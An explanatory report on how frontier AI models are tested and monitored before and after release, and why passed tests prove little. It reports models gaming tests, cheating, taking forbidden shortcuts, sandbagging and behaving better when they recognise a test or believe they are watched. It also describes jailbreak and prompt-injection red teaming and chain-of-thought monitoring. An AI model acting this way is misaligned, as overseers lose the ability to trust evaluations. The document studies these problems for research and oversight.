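# Why pre-deployment testing and monitoring of AI systems remains unresolved, and what it costs

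## What are testing and monitoring, and who does them?

Pre-deployment testing means examining an AI model before its developer releases it to users. Monitoring means watching a model over time, using both software and people, to detect harmful behaviour or misuse. It happens after release and, in some companies, also during training and internal use. Both matter most for frontier AI, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. The companies that build these systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of the testing and nearly all of the monitoring. A few non-profit organisations and government institutes also test some of the models.

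Developers use the results to decide how to release a model. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), a developer that finds its model very capable at hacking or biology may make it decline certain tasks for the general public. If the model lies or does things it wasn't asked to do, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

### From training to public use

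GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a well-documented recent case. Much of the public record comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and their results.

OpenAI trained Astra on filtered datasets, partly to reduce the personal information in them. It also used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results, to teach Astra to write out a long "chain of thought" before answering. OpenAI ran the checks at this stage. In the summer of 2026, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, two other models that OpenAI was testing were involved in a security breach at the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI responded with stricter controls on training and evaluation. After concluding that Astra might be dangerously capable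 in cybersecurity, it added further safeguards, including encrypting the saved copies of the model.

The next stage was internal deployment, the developer's use of a model inside the company. OpenAI's staff use such models as coding agents, which carry out multi-step software tasks using tools. Astra had to pass what OpenAI calls a blocking alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model acts as its developer intends, before internal use could begin. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available. Monitoring software covered every session in which the model used tools, including its chain of thought, and paged people who could stop the work. OpenAI paused any workload that broke these rules until it complied.

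The tests before public release consist largely of evaluations. An evaluation is a structured test that yields a result about a model, and there are three kinds:

- A capability evaluation measures what the model can do. Can it find an unknown flaw in a piece of software and write a working attack? The answer depends partly on elicitation, the effort that testers spend on prompts, tools and computing time to bring out the most a model can do.
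- An evaluation of behavioural tendency, or "propensity", measures what the model does when it has a choice. Does a coding agent that runs into a restriction stop, or does it look for a way round?
- A safeguard evaluation measures whether the protections hold. Can a determined user still get help with a weapon?

To study how Astra tends to behave, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks for which it had used Codex, its coding agent, internally, and counted how often the model's behaviour was flagged. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

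OpenAI relied heavily on red teaming to test the safeguards, with people or automated attackers trying to break the system. One set of tests used jailbreaks, prompts that aim to get past a model's refusals. Half the prompts in each of these tests came from an attacker program that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to see whether the model also resisted attacks it had not been trained against. In a harder version, the attacker could read the model's answers and adapt over several turns, and the model succeeded only if it withstood every one of *n* attempts. This standard is demanding because even if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a model would withstand 100 attempts in a row only about 37% of the time. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests without the additional filters that the public version has, so the scores describe only one layer of protection.

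Outside organizations took part at this stage too. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attack tools, worked with OpenAI on tests of prompt injection, where malicious instructions in a web page or document are meant to redirect an agent. The card also covers alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, both described below.

The developer then decides whether to launch, using its own safety framework. This document sets thresholds of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model needs once it crosses them. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, describes the usual two stages. Internal teams first test whether the model crosses a threshold tied to severe harm, such as substantial help with biological or nuclear weapons. If it does, the developer applies protections, tests them, and judges whether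 the remaining risk is acceptable.

OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that this means Astra can, given suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop new attacks on them without a human directing it at every stage. OpenAI could still release a model that crossed the threshold, but it had to have safeguards in place, even for internal use, and OpenAI itself judged whether they were sufficient.

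OpenAI released Astra in stages, first to some cybersecurity customers and later to other paying customers, while users on the free tier and the cheapest plan got no access. It extended its internal monitoring system to all public use in which Astra works with tools, at what it describes as "significant compute cost". Customers and academics can also test the public product, though they see only what any user sees. OpenAI has also kept updating the card. On 22 September, for instance, it revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original test.

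### Evaluation, audit, certification and regulation

Outsiders can check a developer's work in several ways, which differ in what they can establish and enforce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or organisation, from verification, which determines whether a specific claim is true. An audit, as the paper defines it, does both, with deep access to non-public information. Certification adds a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or organisation meets a published standard, and regulation makes requirements legally enforceable.

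| | Against what criterion? | With what access? | With what power to stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | A question about the model, often without an agreed pass mark | Usually prompts and answers only; more if the developer agrees | None; the developer decides what to do with the findings |
| Audit | The developer's own claims, and stated standards | Non-public systems and records, and interviews with staff | None directly; a bad report may sway boards, customers, insurers or regulators |
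| Certification | A published standard | Whatever the standard prescribes | The certifier can refuse the certificate, which blocks a release only where law or buyers insist on one |
| Regulation | Legal duties | Whatever the law compels the company to hand over | Whatever the law grants, from fines to refusal of approval |

Other industries have all four. Medicines are the clearest example of the power to stop a release. Brundage and colleagues recount that approval before sale became mandatory for drugs only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, which killed more than 100 people. OpenAI needed no comparable approval to release Astra in the United States. Some developers hire security auditors under established schemes such as SOC 2, but those audits examine how a company protects its data and systems, not how a frontier model behaves.

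Most outside scrutiny of frontier models is therefore evaluation, the form with the least formal power. It can still be useful to the developer. The Frontier Model Forum lists three reasons for a company to invite outsiders: to confirm its own results, to test the same claims by different methods, and to borrow expertise or staff it lacks.

### The outside evaluators

A few organisations do much of this work. Brundage and colleagues estimated the staff numbers below from public information around the turn of 2026.

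METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit with about 21 to 50 staff that evaluates frontier models and has reviewed developers' own risk reports. Apollo Research has about 15 to 20 staff and focuses on whether models deceive. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that favours "white-box" methods, which examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It publishes more about its methods and findings than most of its counterparts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models before release, under agreements with developers, but has a much smaller budget than AISI.

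Developers differ in how much access they give outside testers. OpenAI and Anthropic have standing relationships with several of them. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, while Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese system that outsiders had tested before its release.

### The state of outside assessment

The same authors surveyed practice up to December 2025 along seven dimensions. Many of them work for evaluators, and Brundage leads an institute that promotes auditing, so they have an interest in concluding that more auditing is needed. They also know of arrangements that no published source describes, and they relied on that experience where documents were lacking.

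They found the reporting in system cards sparse and inconsistent. Some cards mentioned outside evaluators only in general terms, or left out the methods. Astra's card does name its evaluators, and several organisations now publish full reports on their own websites. Even so, Conrad Stosz told NPR in the autumn of 2026 that transparency was "quite poor overall right now". Stosz heads governance at Transluce and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators.

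Access was mostly "black-box". Evaluators could send a model inputs and study its outputs, as an ordinary user can. A few got access before launch, rarely by more than a few weeks, and some pilots with government institutes, METR and Apollo also included the model's chain of thought. The largest change came in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices and systems. That November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded evaluators.

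Rigour varied widely. Outside teams worked with a fraction of the effort that the best internal teams could apply, and neither usually published a threat model, an account of who might cause which harm and how. Standardisation was at an early stage because nearly every evaluation ran under its own confidential contract. The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to set a common standard with AEF-1, a list of minimum conditions and disclosures for an independent evaluation. Several evaluators have adopted it, including SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities. SecureBio's disclosure on Astra, which NPR reported, shows that evaluations can still fall well short of the standard. Under AEF-1 an evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, but OpenAI agreed to five and SecureBio got four.

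The fifth dimension, continuous monitoring, hardly existed outside the companies. Outside evaluators assessed systems at a single point in time, and developers often changed the systems afterward without letting them reassess. Such changes come quickly. Within four weeks of Astra's launch, OpenAI had added appendices to the card for two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

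The assessments mostly examined the model, and few covered the protections around it. Brundage and colleagues knew of none that examined a frontier company's safety culture. OpenAI's new arrangements are slightly broader. METR, for example, will look at alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

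The last dimension combines scale and independence. Participation was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, and evaluators depended on those developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The pledge could widen participation, but it is also voluntary, and NPR found no law requiring outside evaluation.

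Most outside checks still take place because a developer has invited them. The developer chooses the evaluator and, according to the Frontier Model Forum, the timing and depth of the work. Companies have reasons to keep that choice, since their own teams know the systems best and few outside organisations can yet do the work rigorously and securely. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract, seen by Reuters, that can also bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Most of the remaining evidence is the developer's own account. In Astra's case, the public has mainly OpenAI's word that the blocking evaluation, the restricted internal use and the monitoring took place as described.

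## Why does a passed test not show that a model is safe?

Even if an outsider could confirm that every test on a system card took place exactly as the developer described, the results would prove less than they seem to. A safety test usually looks for something bad, such as a working cyberattack or an agent that ignores its limits. Testers who find it know that the model can produce it, but if they don't find it, they know only that the model didn't produce it with the prompts, tools and time they used.

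### What a failed attempt leaves open

A model may fail a dangerous task because it lacks the ability. It may also fail because the testers gave it poor tools or stopped it too early, which is known as weak elicitation. Or it may have detected the test and performed below its ability.

A model can fail a test of a dangerous skill without revealing much about that skill. The UK's AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, on a simulated attack on industrial control systems. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model didn't finish the attack. It got stuck in the ordinary office network it had to get through to reach the industrial equipment, so AISI learned almost nothing about its skill with the equipment itself.

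A test result also depends on how much computing the model is allowed to use. Testers usually cap the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes while it works. Another of AISI's simulations, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step takeover of a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens each. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million. A test capped at 10 million would therefore have shown every model failing, even though Mythos Preview can sometimes complete the attack with a higher cap.

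In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI technical paper, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect across seven benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. For each model, they plotted the share of attempts that had succeeded against the number of tokens used. If that curve is still rising at the token cap, the final score is a lower bound. To judge whether it had levelled off, they compared the scores at the cap and at half the cap, and counted growth as weak if it was less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. On 71 smaller hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

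The token budget can change a test's result enough to affect a decision about release. AISI measures hacking tasks by how long they take a human, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, that length rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, warns that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could put it over a developer's danger threshold.

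More computing doesn't raise scores on every test. McFadyen and colleagues found that scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a tenfold increase in the budget added about 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models and the sample had only 12 problems. The largest gains seem to come on tasks where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it works. The researchers deliberately used simple methods, so a better method might still raise scores where theirs levelled off.

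A successful simulated attack supports only a narrow claim about what a model can do. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, and said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones. To conclude that a model cannot carry out such an attack, testers would have to show that no reasonable budget, tool or prompt would have changed the result.

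### How many clean trials are enough?

Better elicitation does little for failures that are simply rare. Here the limit is statistical. Let *p* be the probability that a model fails on any one use, and suppose that testers run *n* independent trials. The probability that all of them come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that probability to 5%:

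(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the clean run alone cannot establish that.

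| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 100 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

Ruling out a failure rate of one per million uses thus takes about 3 million trials without a failure. Even then, a product with 100 million uses a day could fail 100 times a day. That would be tolerable if the failures were rude answers, but not if they were usable instructions for a chemical weapon. Most tests have far fewer than 3 million trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day.

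A large developer can run three million short prompts, but three million long agent runs are much harder, since AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 each on average at its 50-million-token limit. Someone or something also has to grade every output, and a grader that misses one failure in ten makes the count unreliable.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are a random sample of everything users will ask the model to do. But once a model is public, people connect it to software and give it jobs that nobody had in mind during testing, and the earlier trials do not establish the failure rate in these new uses.

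A failure rate measured on random requests doesn't predict how often a model will fail under attack, because attackers choose their inputs. A prompt that defeats the model's safeguards might turn up by chance only once in a billion ordinary requests, so three million random trials would almost certainly miss it. An attacker who finds it can use it a thousand times in an afternoon and post it online. The average failure rate is then of little use, because the risk depends on how hard the prompt is to find. Red teaming tests that more directly, but it doesn't give a statistical bound as random testing does, since a team that finds nothing may have searched in the wrong place.

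### An old problem in software

Engineers faced the same arithmetic problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft and industrial plants. Two papers from 1993 describe it.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, began with the formula used above. If each input has probability *p* of causing a failure, the probability of at least one failure in *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. They applied it to a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy of such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

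Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem. The worst faults show up first, and each remaining one takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that when a command and control system was tested, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time. Similarly, when a developer finds a dangerous answer and retrains the model, it strictly speaking has a different model and must restart the count of clean trials.

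Littlewood and Strigini also express this limit as a simple formula. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the observer had no prior opinion about it, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is 1,000/(1,000 + *t*). For another 1,000 hours, the chance is one half. A clean record therefore supports a prediction only about as far ahead as the record is long.

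Other evidence doesn't fully make up for the limits of testing. Engineers trust a new bridge partly because they can build it to carry far more than its expected load. Software has no equivalent margin, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than too much of some measurable stress. A developer's track record is also limited evidence. If a method has succeeded in all *n* previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the expected probability of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so eight successes give 90%. Even this assumes that the next product closely resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful for a frontier model meant to do things its predecessors couldn't.

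Engineers still face this problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but includes a warning that very high reliability is extremely difficult to demonstrate this way.

The comparison with aircraft is imperfect, because few uses of a chatbot need aviation-grade reliability and testers can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. For AI models, running enough trials is often the smaller problem. General-purpose models have more trouble meeting Littlewood and Strigini's other condition, that test cases be statistically representative of real use. Unlike a flight-control program, which has one job, a general-purpose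 model is given new jobs by its users all the time.

### Can rare failures be forecast?

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, propose a partial solution, which is to estimate the probability that each prompt produces the bad behaviour. A normal test records only whether a prompt produced a bad answer. But a model's answers vary between attempts, and a prompt that it refuses 99 times may get a bad answer on the hundredth. The estimates are informative even when a test records no failures, because some prompts are more likely than others to produce the behaviour.

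The method then works as follows:

1. Measure this probability for each prompt in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small values so that they are easier to compare.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of how rare they are: the top 1 in 100, the top 1 in 1,000, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line through them and extend it to the worst prompt one would expect among 10,000 or 100,000.

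The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores in a large sample follow one of a few known patterns. The researchers assume the pattern that makes the line approximately straight.

The researchers tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict how bad the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and this rose to 86% when they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because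 they give false reassurance.

In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. This is easy to calculate but is only a stand-in for the probability that it would give useful harmful instructions. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options under different customers' instructions, but only on multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how it acts in open-ended work.

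A tenfold error is small for a forecast of this kind, but it can matter a great deal to a release decision, because one failure a day may be an incident while ten may be a crisis. The tests also covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale. The researchers expect the line to extend further, but they couldn't check this because it would have required millions or billions of prompts.

The more serious limit is that Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source. Their simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's answers, and nobody put the model to a new use. The method therefore helps account for the larger number of prompts in deployment, but not for the different ways people use the model there. It also relies on test prompts that come close to causing a failure. If a failure comes from a quite different type of prompt, the ten highest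 scores may contain no trace of it. The researchers suggest running the forecast on live traffic after release, which would keep the sample closer to real use.

### Tests that wear out

Even a well-designed test is useful for only a limited time. Models improve until they pass nearly everything, the answers leak into training data, and people who inspect the questions closely find faults in them. All three problems affected two sets of programming tasks within about two years.

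OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source projects, in August 2024. Three experts reviewed each problem. The model gets the code and a description of a bug, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI uses progress on such tasks in its Preparedness Framework, so errors in the tasks can affect safety decisions as well as marketing.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Either the models or the benchmark could have reached a limit. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Often the hidden tests required a detail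 that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected repairs that worked.

The audit also found that leaked answers had raised scores. Every frontier model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the problem, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, its chain of thought included details from the project's release notes. Because the faulty tests had also lowered scores, nobody could tell what the total meant.

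OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. An automated review supervised by researchers found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. If the 30% estimate is right, at least ten percentage points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks.

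Some of the broken tasks have hidden tests so loose that an incomplete repair passes. A success therefore proves an ability only if the task was new to the model and the grading was sound. Broken tasks may also partly explain the earlier finding by McFadyen and colleagues that nearly doubling the token budget on SWE-bench Pro added only 0.3 percentage points, because more computing cannot reliably satisfy a requirement that appears nowhere in the task.

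A benchmark can also become too easy to measure the best models. The most widely cited example is the time horizon, which METR staff introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, records which ones a model completes, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people need. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

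The estimate depends on having enough tasks near that point, and few of the tasks are long. METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, which raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. None lasts more than 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set. A model that completes nearly all the tasks has a long horizon, but the data can't show whether it is 20 hours or 200.

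The estimates were already quite uncertain before models reached that range. In a discussion of the method's limits, METR (2026) puts the error at roughly a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. The METR researcher who wrote it had no idea whether the true figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR (2026) calculated in March that other reasonable choices of curve would lower the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35%, and could double the horizon at which they succeed 80% of the time. The figures also apply mainly to software and research tasks. Horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a graphical interface, were 40 to 100 times shorter.

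Losing a hard benchmark is worse for safety than ranking models imprecisely. A developer can argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous only if the model fails tests that a dangerous model would pass. Once the model passes all of them, the developer must either find harder tests or argue that its safeguards will hold.

### From the model to the deployed system

Most of these measurements are of a model in a fixed set-up. But people use the model as part of a system, where it also has tools, instructions from a customer, outside documents and sometimes other agents. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies evaluation, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. She said each step from a model to a system to several agents adds more sources of variance to the results.

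If customers run a product with 20 sets of tools for 50 kinds of work, there are 1,000 combinations to test. Three thousand clean trials looked respectable in the table above, but spread evenly they give three per combination, enough to rule out only failure rates above about 63% for each one. Testers can conclude more from the same trials if they have reason to think that the combinations behave alike. That is hard to know in advance when agents pass work to one another, because one agent's mistake becomes another's instructions.

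The surrounding system can also make a model safer, as the filters around the public version of Astra are meant to do. But showing that the filters help requires testing the whole system, with all its variety.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the settings where testers got them. Still, he thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they aren't doing it to pursue a long-term goal beyond that task.

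## Can a test be trusted if the model knows it is a test?

Frontier models often recognise when they are being tested, which is a separate problem from the limits described so far. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that each generation of its models is better at recognising tests. Signs of a test include made-up data, tools that return inconsistent answers, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular response.

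People often run together three things a model may do in a test, which distort the result in different ways:

- Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Recognition alone changes nothing. If the model then acts differently, the test can make it look either safer or less safe than it is in real use.
- Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, means doing worse than the model could. It lowers scores on capability tests, so a dangerous model may look harmless.
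- Score-gaming means earning credit without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a fault in the grading. It usually raises scores, so the model looks more capable than it is.

A model can recognise a test and still do the task honestly. It can also exploit a faulty grader without realising it is being tested, because ordinary programming work also has automatic checks.

### How well do models recognise tests?

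*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers used 746 records of interactions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about a record, such as whether it seemed to serve a real need or to probe the model's behaviour. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

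The researchers then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen real interaction. This measure, AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. It ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest in each family did best. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise tests.

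These scores measure what a model can detect when asked, which may be more than it detects unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat them as an upper bound. That assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

Another way to measure awareness is to count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. Anthropic found significantly more of these remarks in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models. But a model may represent a situation as a test internally without writing anything about it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for such hidden recognition in six open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect:

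1. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator.
2. They subtracted the model's internal activity on the evaluator prompts from its activity on the real-user prompts, and averaged the differences. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that runs from "test" to "real use".
3. They measured where new prompts fell along this direction.

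In every model, an internal measure taken from at least one layer separated test questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that the model knew it was being tested, and the internal measure barely predicted which answers did (the correlation was below 0.19). The 0.7 is somewhat inflated because it comes from each model's best layer. Real chats also differ from test questions in subject and style, and the measure may partly reflect those differences.

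Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being in a test. Fewer such remarks would not have shown that the model was unaware of the tests, because it could have recognised them without saying so.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI described an experimental training run in which evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint post from the same organisations, says that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

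The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran two Anthropic models through a trap that offered a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line stating that the exercise measured agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without that line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one trap.

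A study of ten mostly older models provides similar evidence. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that the models followed a rule about 5 to 50 percentage points more often when told that someone might monitor their answers than when told that nobody would. The researchers worded the rules differently for different values, such as sympathy or autonomy, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of the value from the effect of the wording.

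In November 2026, however, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that all six models they studied respected warnings less often in a test called "Respecting warnings" than in similar situations from anonymised Codex records. The differences ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

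The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. According to Infobae, models that correctly guessed that the test was about warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time, because a model that expects a trick finds a warning suspicious. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched tests to real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample. In their data, models also sometimes mistake real work for a test, in which case their behaviour in tests may carry over into real use.

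Testers therefore have no standard way to correct for evaluation awareness, because the bias it causes differs between models and tests and can make results look better or worse.

This makes one of OpenAI's main results on Astra hard to interpret. OpenAI tested models on a set of difficult hacking problems that included a forbidden way to score. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use it in most runs, while Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical essay, objects that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. Astra may be better behaved than its predecessor, or only better at spotting traps. Its reasoning about grading doesn't prove that it avoided the shortcut because it suspected a test, but the result doesn't rule that out. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish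 reliability across settings.

### The effect of a user's name

A model may respond differently to different people even when the task is the same. Coding tools such as Claude Code put the user's email address in the text the model reads, which may reveal who is asking. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, August 2026) tested whether this information changes how models respond.

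The researchers created 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the American public. The model had four tasks: predicting its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimating its chance of solving a hard problem, grading an answer, and responding to a request that might be harmful. For each task, the model received the same roughly 100 items under every identity. The researchers then subtracted the general public's average result from each identity's result.

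The average shifts were small. With well-known AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the problem. Its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It also more often reasoned before answering, by 4 percentage points in the dilemmas. With invented employees of the same organisations, the shifts were in the same direction but smaller. Claude was more cautious about its own abilities and conduct, but on average it didn't refuse more requests.

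The effects varied widely between individuals, and eight of the ten people with the largest overall effect were safety researchers. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own predicted conduct fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. The model showed 14 points more suspicion towards the linguist Emily Bender than towards the general public. Zhong and colleagues stress that these effects are not evidence about the people themselves, and they think the behaviour is almost certainly an accident of training.

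The team also compared how 24 models from six families responded to Askell and to ordinary users. Of these, 22 reported lower confidence to her, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Recent models rarely mentioned the user in their reasoning. In the main experiment, an automated judge found that 0.84% of runs mentioned the user and 1.5% mentioned an evaluation.

The study mostly measured what models report about themselves and how they grade, so it can't show that they do dangerous work differently for different people. It does show that tests using invented people and companies could miss behaviour that only a real, recognisable user triggers. A safety researcher who tests under her own name could also see behaviour that ordinary users don't.

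### One set of runs, three time horizons

Score-gaming is easier to see than evaluation awareness, but it can still make a result almost useless. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent set-up. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids.

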